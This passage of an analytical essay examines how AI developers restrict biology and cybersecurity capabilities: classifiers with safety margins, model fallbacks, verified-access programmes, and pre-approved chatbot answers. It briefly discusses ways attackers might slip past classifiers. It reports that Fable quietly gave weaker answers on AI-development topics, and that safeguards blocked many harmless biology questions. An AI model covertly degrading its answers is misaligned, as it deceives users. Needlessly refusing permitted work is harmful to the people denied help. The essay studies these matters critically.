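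One of its tests used a type of virus that delivers gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a deny-list of weapons questions would not catch a request that mentions only gene therapy.

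Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two more examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning an attack could describe the work in the same words. Anthropic argues that it was better to block nearly everything than to rely on recognising bad intent, because misuse could be catastrophic.

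Anthropic was also unsure how dangerous the model was. Its *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but calls this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on such a weapon.

Anthropic could instead have held the model back until the classifier was more precise, which it estimates would have taken weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, so the estimate looks fair. Blocking biology let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to avoid a delay.

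### How a question reaches the weaker model

To build the biology classifier, Anthropic first writes rules describing which content to block and which to allow. It then prepares training examples based on the rules and trains a small model on them. Because the classifier learns the rules only through these examples, it may misapply a clearly written rule if the examples cover it badly.

Anthropic also has to decide where the classifier should start blocking. It places biology requests on a scale from clearly harmful, through dual-use and very probably harmless, to clearly harmless. The classifier is meant to block clearly harmful and dual-use requests, plus some very probably harmless ones. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin. At launch, the margin covered most of the harmless questions people ask about biology.

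With a margin, an attacker whose wording barely gets through should gain little. Something similar happened with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, which also has a margin. After someone reported a way past it, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifier had been blocking as a precaution. A margin helps less when an attacker disguises a harmful question as one unrelated to biology.

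The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memories of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When the classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another block because the original question is still in the conversation.

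Users can turn the fallback off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic was less open about its handling of cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable quietly gave weaker answers to requests on this subject. After a backlash from researchers and developers, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback by 11 June. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people soon notice a wrongful refusal holds only if the refusal is visible. Even the visible fallback could be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic's coding agent recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so people testing Fable had to search the logs to see which answers came from Opus.

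An attacker can also learn from the notice which wordings fail. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. But at the launch price of $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), a 1,000-token question costs one cent, so the 299 attempts in the earlier calculation would cost only about $3. Looking for patterns across many requests is probably a better defence. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

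### The complaints

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, objects that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist adds that a history of interest in biology could plausibly get all of a person's questions refused. This is a reasonable guess, because the classifier also reads stored memories. Anthropic's August announcement supports the complaint about everyday questions, since it lists interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning about biology among the uses that would now trigger far fewer fallbacks.

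The biologist is more worried that if Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without good public evidence, regulators may restrict every company's models and hold back research on new treatments. The system card partly addresses this concern, because it describes tests by outside specialists and some of the model's weaknesses. However, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and made the final judgment.

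Anthropic acknowledged that it was blocking harmless questions. At launch, it warned users that the safeguards were stricter than it would like, and in August it wrote that it had known they would frustrate legitimate users. It considered this an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding a catastrophe.

Anthropic also pointed out at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback on any subject. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected, because most sessions probably had nothing to do with biology. The harm from a false block also varied a lot between users. A student asking how cells divide would have got a good answer from Opus 4.8, but a drug researcher lost most of the benefit of the new model.

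### The August update and Fable 5.2

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable still blocked requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

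If the tests used the same mix of requests before and after the update, and the new classifier let through only harmless ones, at least 85% of the original blocks were false blocks. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, gives the 85% figure only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In that case, the drop in fallbacks across all biology requests would be smaller, unless nearly all the original fallbacks came from those harmless requests. Anthropic does not explain why the two descriptions differ.

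Anthropic did not publish a false allow rate with the update, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Discarding 85% of the old classifier's alarms at random would also produce 85% fewer fallbacks, so the figure alone does not show that the new classifier is better at telling which requests should trigger it. The launch announcement describes more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but no such test for biology.

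Even a published false allow rate would not show whether the update was worth the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each false block costs the user $1, since Opus still gives an answer, and that a biological attack would cost $10 billion. Removing a million false blocks saves $1 million, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an attack by less than 1 in 10,000. Nobody could measure such a small change with sample questions, because it also depends on how many dangerous people use the model and whether they could do the laboratory work. But the rate would at least show outsiders whether the new classifier misses more than the old one.

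Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell about 40% from Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as the updated Fable 5. If the two reductions are comparable, biology blocks are now about 91% below their level at launch (1 − 0.15 × 0.6).

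| | Fable 5 at launch (June) | Fable 5 after the update (August) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and coursework questions | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Biology research | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Model that answers instead | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Reported change in biology blocks | – | About 85% fewer than at launch | About 40% fewer than Fable 5.1 |

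In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. For everyone else, the block now also covers Opus 5.5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable's because it is better at biology than Opus 5. A virologist without special access therefore usually gets an answer from Opus 5, whether they choose Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

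The difference between the blocked model and its fallback is also growing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's tests of how much the models help people with biology research. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A more capable model increases both the harm a false allow could do and the value of the research a false block delays. Anthropic can make false blocks less damaging by improving the fallback, as it did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.

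### An allow-list inside a deny-list

Fable answers questions on any subject that Anthropic has not restricted, so its restricted subjects, including biology, form a deny-list. Within biology, the launch version did the opposite and blocked nearly everything by default. Anthropic later permitted specific uses, such as interpreting lab results, much like adding entries to an allow-list.

This arrangement has an advantage over the old deny-list of weapons questions. The classifier can block a request for a dangerous use of biology that Anthropic never considered, because it only has to recognise the subject, not the danger or the person's intent.

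However, a request that the classifier does not recognise as biology passes, just as an unlisted item passes a deny-list. Someone might replace the letters of a genetic sequence with arbitrary symbols and present the task as a pattern puzzle. But this could also prevent the model from identifying the sequence as a virus and using what it has learned about biology. The attacker needs a disguise that the large model can decode but the small classifier cannot. Ball and colleagues proved that such disguises exist for some models, but did not prove it for the ones companies sell.

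The August update also makes it harder to predict whether the classifier will block a biology question that nobody anticipated. Anthropic names some permitted uses, such as health and education, and some blocked fields, such as virology. A question about how an unfamiliar soil bacterium digests plastic might belong to neither group. If the classifier blocks it, biology is still under default deny, but if it lets the question through, Anthropic has replaced a short deny-list of weapons questions with a longer one of research fields. Anthropic's announcement does not include the rules that would settle this.

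When a question is blocked on Fable, Opus 5 answers it unless its own, narrower safeguards intervene. The block therefore restricts access to Fable's greater ability rather than to the subject itself, and only for people who go through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

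## Approving users and purposes in advance

Fable's classifier can detect a question about viruses, but not whether a vaccine researcher or a would-be poisoner typed it. Computer security has the same problem. Suppose a company's security team finds a flaw in its payroll software and asks an AI model for an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) to prove that the flaw is serious and later to test the repair. A thief who wants the payroll data would ask for the same code. Because the wording doesn't distinguish these users, some developers also consider who is asking and loosen their blocks for people they have vetted.

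In the earlier cost formula, checking users lowers q, the share of requests that are harmful, so a looser gate makes sense for approved users even at higher stakes. But attackers have good reason to apply too, and q falls only as far as reviewers can spot them. A biological weapon could do enough damage to justify a strict gate even when q is tiny, which is a reason to block some requests for everyone.

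### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide that the company updated in October 2026, gives more detailed rules than OpenAI does. The programme loosens Claude's cybersecurity blocks and has three tiers. Defense Access is for people who protect systems, for example by analysing malware or confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and it covers writing exploits. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The payroll company's team would need Red Team Access.

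An administrator applies on the company's behalf, describes the team's work, and proves their own identity and the company's, giving its legal name, address and registration number. An in-house team also has to show that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a scheme that has for at least a year paid outsiders who report flaws. The company names the team's leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and supplies evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. For security measures such as background checks, the company only has to attest that they are in place.

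Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is currently slowing reviews. The target for Defense Access is two days, and a team that qualifies can use it while waiting for a higher tier. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approval applies to one account, not the whole company. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is a letter that the company Fintable received in September under the older, single-tier rules. It identifies the account for which Anthropic would stop blocking basic penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) by default. Any other account needs its own application. Under the October rules, a company that uses Anthropic's developer console must also put its approved people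 in a separate workspace. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved people. If the company exceeds that number, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit.

Members must normally let Anthropic store their prompts and Claude's replies, so that staff can review what automated monitors flag. The default storage period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers who already had an exemption from storage can keep it.

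None of these steps lets the gate check the purpose of an individual request. A member of the payroll company's team could ask for an exploit and use it against another firm that runs the same software, and the request would look the same as a permitted one. An approved user is therefore a broad entry on an allow-list, like the entry that let the assistant email anything to the boss. Anthropic depends on the company to authorise each test and on its own monitoring to detect misuse.

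Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its guide lists no expiry date for approvals, so an approval could outlast the facts that justified it, for instance if the customer's company changes owners. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* partly addresses this by requiring customers to report any material change to the information in their applications.

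### What approval unlocks

Anthropic blocks some requests regardless of who sends them. According to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, Anthropic distinguishes prohibited uses from dual-use ones by whether they have a legitimate defensive purpose. Writing ransomware has little or no such purpose, so it stays prohibited even for approved users. Exploiting a vulnerability has an obvious defensive purpose, so it counts as dual-use. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The rule about stated intent doesn't stop people who keep their intent hidden. The ban on denial-of-service attacks may also block some legitimate work, because companies sometimes overload their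 own systems to test them.

OpenAI built a separate family of models for biology, called GPT-Rosalind. The models launched in April to qualified US businesses, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. During the early release, applicants had to show that their research had a clear public benefit, name someone accountable for safety and pass a government ID check, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

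OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) explains that the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats vetted access as the primary safeguard. OpenAI did not deploy automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. It still trained the model to refuse requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but this training does not guarantee a refusal. If OpenAI approves the wrong customer, it may revoke access later based on its monitoring, but it can't take back answers the customer has already read.

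The model's weaknesses limit the damage somewhat. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology or creating biological threats, and it did worse in those areas than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses about ten times as much computing per task.

OpenAI has since divided access to GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Research tier for frontier biology and a Discovery tier for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring, and need a further review to move up to the Research tier. Monitoring these less-vetted users more closely is sensible if reviewers are less sure of them.

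Organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply to use OpenAI's general models for approved biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, while still blocking answers associated with weapons. OpenAI also sponsors access for people who build defences against disease and biological attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names one recipient, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screeners have to analyse dangerous sequences to reject them, so a block on the whole topic would stop this defensive work.

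Anthropic was slower to give biologists its strongest models. In July 2026 it said rare-disease projects it funded might get exemptions from its biology classifiers. In August it enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government. Researchers now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but Anthropic's page for the model lists no criteria or waiting times for that programme.

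The table also includes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives Mythos models to selected organisations that defend important software. A dash marks a detail that the developer's programme pages do not specify.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What approval unlocks | What stays blocked | What the developer stores or monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Malware analysis and checks of reported flaws; in higher tiers, exploits and tests of critical systems | Prohibited uses such as extortion and mass destruction of data | Prompts and replies by default; staff review flagged activity |
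| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life science researchers | Mythos 5.2's advanced biology abilities | – | Prompts and replies, for 30 days by default |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected defenders of critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models for finding and fixing flaws | – | Prompts and replies, for 30 days by default |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | General models for approved biology research | Anything outside the approved uses, by contract | –; customers must report misuse within 24 hours |
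| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations with legitimate research and strong security; labs at US universities | Sophisticated biology questions | Help with biological weapons or harmful hacking | Automated classifiers, account signals and some specialist review |

### What approved users have done with the access

Project Glasswing is the best evidence that restricted access can be useful. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, many of them suppliers of software for critical infrastructure. By then the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version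 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in a previous version tested with an earlier Anthropic model.

Most of the serious findings appear to be real. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% of them. These results show that approved organisations did valuable work with the model, but not how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with open access.

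The benefit of a head start also depends on how quickly people fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time before attackers obtained similar models, but it now says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws. Approving more organisations to look for flaws won't help much if the same few volunteers have to fix them. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, part of it for patching.

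People can also benefit from a restricted model without prompting it themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns descriptions of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit because they don't write its prompts.

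This lets companies that are not approved for direct access use some of the model's ability. But an attacker could also use a detailed description of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, yet anyone can copy open-source code into their own account. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic checks ownership.

### Refusing the right people and approving the wrong ones

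Like any gate, reviewers can err in both directions.

The rules are certain to exclude some legitimate users. Even a highly skilled independent security researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, because Anthropic reserves the higher tiers for organisations. A small testing firm without an established credential, such as a recognised accreditation, must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations, and its special plan for academic labs covers only US universities. These rules favour established institutions, which are easier to check but not necessarily more honest.

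Developers can reduce the number of people who need approval by improving the safeguards that apply to everyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic let ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them, which helped reduce false blocks in cybersecurity by 60%. An independent researcher who only wants to find flaws may no longer need Anthropic's approval.

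Wrongful approvals are harder to prevent, because verifying a user's identity does not establish what they intend to do. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* more cautiously describes uses that could have contributed to weapons development, and notes that the disclosure met some scepticism. Neither report says that the scientists belonged to an access programme. But if Anthropic judged them correctly, a scientist with a legitimate laboratory could pass every identity and affiliation check and still be dangerous.

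An honest user's account can also be compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved person has a 1% chance per year of having their account compromised, independently of the others. With 75 people, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 53% (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). With 25 people, Anthropic's limit for Specialized Access, it is about 22%. Small teams reduce the risk considerably, but a large company with Defense Access has no default limit on users.

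Anthropic requires multi-factor logins in every tier and currently tells applicants to replace API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach Claude, at least every seven days. Someone with a stolen key could still make thousands of automated requests in a week. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. OpenAI's biology terms address insiders more directly by requiring customers to make a named person responsible for insider threats, review access periodically and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

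Defenders of verified access can reply that an anonymous user has even less to lose. An approved company signs a contract, gives its real name and could lose a valuable tool, and investigators have somewhere to start if something goes wrong. OpenAI's terms also require most customers to cover its costs if their misuse leads to third-party claims. That gives a large drug company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it would do little to deter a terrorist, and a small laboratory could never pay for the damage from an epidemic. Stored records may also be of limited use, since a weapons project could easily outlast the 30 days Anthropic keeps them by default.

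Published figures do not yet show how often reviewers make either mistake. The companies' programme pages contain no approval rates or counts of misuse by approved users. Anthropic gives target waiting times but no actual ones. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence of safety, because the developers hold most of the records and choose what to publish. They could report how many applicants they approve in each tier and how many accounts they later suspend, which would give attackers little help.

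### Who should decide

A developer that approves users also decides who gets an advantage over competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power, because security firms now compete partly on access to models. Schneier's worry about whoever keeps the list also applies here. Anthropic sells its own security product, and has announced its own drug programmes while deciding which other drug researchers may use Mythos. That is a conflict of interest even if Anthropic has treated every applicant fairly. Refused applicants can apply again under Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program, but the guide mentions no appeal outside the company.

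Anthropic has given up some of this discretion by relying on outside credentials. A testing firm can support its application with an accreditation from an industry body or a public record of flaws it has found, so Anthropic does not have to judge the firm's reputation itself. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders object to them.

A government could choose the users instead. In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Officials said they had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, presumably because it could not quickly establish its customers' nationality. Nationality is a crude test of whether someone will misuse a model, and the shutdown cut off every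 user, including American defenders.

Many security experts criticised the government's action. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and an executive at an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for it. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. His finding is consistent with Anthropic's account that the bypass reached only routine defensive work. But David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said that Anthropic had itself alarmed officials in April by describing Mythos as, in effect, a cyber weapon. The government lifted the controls within weeks, and Anthropic prepared to restore Fable worldwide, as Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*.

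The administration went on to approve individual customers for OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the model's release in late June to about 20 approved organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The restriction lasted about two weeks, ending with a worldwide launch accompanied by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July.

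A government has a better claim than a company to weigh risks to the public, and it may have intelligence about attackers that no company has. But in June the administration was still developing its framework for reviewing models, so companies had little guidance on how to qualify. The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had sued after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk for raising concerns about the use of AI in war. That dispute makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether officials restricted Anthropic's models only because of the risk the models posed.

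Companies and the government now share some of these decisions. Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government, and the two jointly review every application for Specialized Access. If a European grid operator wants its testers to use Claude at that level, both an American company and the American government will review the request.

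## Approving answers in advance

A company that can't vet all its users can instead approve its replies in advance. Older chatbots mostly worked this way, matching each question to a prewritten reply, as Stanley and Lettie (2024) explain in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE. Language models made it unnecessary to write replies in advance, but companies that stopped doing so also lost the chance to check replies before users saw them.

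Stanley and Lettie describe two early failures. In February 2024, Air Canada had to refund money to a passenger its chatbot misinformed. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but a tribunal said a customer couldn't be expected to know that some parts of the site were more accurate than others. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that contradicted the city's policies on basic topics and gave some answers that could have led people to break the law. The city added a disclaimer and began calling the launch a period of testing.

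In both cases, people asked ordinary questions and were not trying to attack the system. The organisation already had a policy on each question, so it could easily have written a stored answer.

### Three ways to control an answer

*Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that wants an assistant to answer questions from patients preparing for surgery. A patient might ask when she has to stop eating.

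The hospital could keep a fixed library of approved answers. A model reads the question and returns only the number of a library entry, and ordinary code sends the stored text. Every patient then reads words that a clinician approved, unless the hospital lets the model reword the text to sound friendlier, which could turn "no food" into "only a light snack". The model may still pick the entry for the wrong operation, and the clinician may have approved a mistake.

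A second design limits the model to approved sources. The system searches the hospital's leaflets for relevant passages, and the model writes a reply based on them. This handles many more questions, but the hospital has approved only the leaflets, not the reply. The search may return the wrong leaflet, and the model may misstate the right one or add a detail that isn't in it. Stanley and Lettie warn that as the document collection grows, the search becomes less likely to find everything relevant, and replies become less faithful to the sources. A link to the leaflet lets patients check the reply, but those who trust the reply have little reason to do so.

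In the third design, the model drafts a reply and a nurse approves it before the patient sees it. The nurse can handle questions nobody foresaw and notice that this patient has diabetes. The hospital can guarantee only that somebody had the chance to stop the reply, since a nurse with a long queue is as prone to approval fatigue as anyone else. Meincke and Terwiesch describe six ways to divide work between a chatbot and an employee, including this one, but give no error rates for any of them. Anthropic's finding that testers missed most dangerous commands doesn't apply directly here, because a nurse reading about fasting knows the subject. In another of the six arrangements, the employee audits replies after the customer has received them, which can improve later answers but can't stop a bad reply from being sent.

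The hospital can use pre-approved responses for specific high-stakes questions and let the model answer the rest, as Stanley and Lettie suggest.

### From a list of topics to a withdrawn answer

The hospital first lists its sensitive topics, those where a wrong answer could injure someone, break the law or commit the hospital to something it never agreed to. Past incidents are a good place to start. Stanley and Lettie derived ten categories of risk from 52 reported chatbot failures, including chatbots making deals or promises their owners did not intend.

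Each topic then needs an owner, a named person responsible for the accuracy of its answer. For fasting, this might be the head of anaesthesia. The owner writes the answer or edits a model's draft, and a second person reviews it.

Adobe's *Response Library*, the documentation for a feature of its chat software, describes a simple version of this review. Every question and response the software generates is first marked "need review", and website visitors receive only approved ones. This guards against answers the model has made up. However, an answer that an employee types in goes from "Processing" to "Approved" within a few minutes without a separate review, so the default doesn't guard against employees' mistakes. The documentation also mentions no owner or expiry date for answers, so a hospital using such a library would have to track both itself.

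An entry in the hospital's library might look like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When do I have to stop eating before my operation? |
| Answer | Version 3 of the approved text |
| Suitable for | Adults having planned surgery under general anaesthetic |
| Send to a nurse instead | Children, pregnant patients, anyone who takes insulin |
| Owner | Head of anaesthesia |
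| Reviewer and date | Senior ward nurse, 2 November 2026 |
| Source | The hospital's fasting policy |
| Expiry date | 2 May 2027 |
| Fallback | The surgical nurses' phone line |

Next, the hospital needs a router, software that checks whether an incoming question is sensitive and sends it to the right place. A 2025 post by Anthony JC on ServiceNow's community site describes one in the company's workplace software. An administrator chooses or creates a sensitive topic, adds example phrases such as "I was harassed", and picks a destination. When an employee's message fits the topic, the software blocks the AI's answer, logs the event, and either passes the conversation to a live agent or opens a case with human resources.

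The hospital's log should record which version of which answer each patient received. If the head of anaesthesia discovers an error, the hospital can contact the patients who received that answer. Staff should be able to withdraw one answer within minutes, without waiting for a software update. They also have to make sure that questions on the subject go to the fallback. If the system lets a model answer whatever the library doesn't cover, deleting a faulty entry could send those questions to the model.

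### What the router misses

Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month, of which 200 are sensitive, and the router catches 95% of the sensitive ones. It sends those 190 to the library or a nurse, and the other 10 go to a model that writes its own answers. If the model gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in ten sensitive questions, one patient a month gets such an answer on average.

The hospital could instead send only approved answers. The 10 missed questions would then get the fallback, provided the software didn't match them to the wrong entry. But nobody can write an answer to every question. If 40% of the 9,800 ordinary questions match no approved answer, 3,920 go unanswered, or 392 for each sensitive question kept from the model. Staff would need about 327 hours to answer them all at five minutes each, roughly the monthly work of two full-time employees.

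A more cautious router may be a less disruptive remedy. Suppose the router also flags 3% of ordinary questions by mistake (294), and adjusting it to find 99% of sensitive questions raises this to 10% (980). The adjustment keeps 8 more sensitive questions from the model and adds 686 false flags, or about 86 for each, which is far fewer than 392. However, 2 sensitive questions still reach the model. Whether they justify default deny depends on the worst thing the model could tell a patient.

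The router will probably miss indirectly worded questions more often than plain ones. An employee who asks how to change teams because of something a manager did may use none of the phrases that an administrator listed under harassment. A router tested only on plainly worded questions will look better than it is, so the hospital should also test it on indirect ones.

### How brokers approve what they tell investors

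Financial firms had to solve a similar problem long before chatbots. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has a rule titled *2210. Communications with the Public*. The rule belongs to a set of communications rules that took effect in February 2013, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29*.

A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a qualified supervisor at the firm generally has to approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise and review but doesn't have to approve message by message. Under these definitions, a library answer that recommends a fund to hundreds of customers would need approval first, while a reply that a model writes for one customer looks like correspondence.

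That division makes sense for letters written by people, because a bad letter misleads far fewer customers than a bad advertisement. It suits a language model less well, because the same model writes to every customer. It may repeat one mistake thousands of times in slightly different words, and no single message would cross the threshold of 25.

The rule also exempts posts in interactive online forums from prior approval, as well as messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products, though the firm must still supervise both. Firms must also file some material with FINRA, but they need not refile a template if they update only certain details, such as statistics or factual descriptions of market events. This resembles the templates with blanks that Glukhov and colleagues proposed for AI, with a restriction on what may fill the blanks.

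FINRA requires firms to keep a copy of each retail communication, the dates of its first and last use, the name of the supervisor who approved it and the date of approval. An answer library needs the same records. The rule shows that a large industry can operate with prior approval, but not how much bad advice approval prevents.

The amount of scrutiny depends partly on a firm's record. For its first year as a member, a firm must file material for public media with FINRA at least 10 business days before using it. If an established firm departs from the rule's standards, FINRA can require it to file in advance again.

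### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah now applies the same principle to software. On 5 October 2026, the state let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The app scores the acne's severity and picks a treatment from a list of eight creams, gels and similar skin medicines (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

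The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the app may not prescribe pills, including the powerful acne drug isotretinoin. It must also block users or refer them to a clinician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. The state calls these exclusions "hard stops".

The list of medicines limits how much harm a wrong choice can do. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app could still choose the wrong medicine or mistake another skin condition for acne, so physicians check its choices in three stages.

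| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | The app sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported side effect or disagreement |

To move to the next stage, the app must treat enough patients, its prescriptions must match the physicians' judgment at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss a single hard stop, according to law firm Holland & Knight's summary of the agreement, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state must also agree. After a serious failure, Nolla must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to having physicians review everything.

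Loosening review in stages makes it strictest at the start, when nobody knows how often the app errs with real patients. Physicians can check every prescription at that point because there are few. As the number of patients grows, checking every prescription takes more time, and each further check adds less information. If the app has performed well by then, physicians' time is better spent elsewhere.

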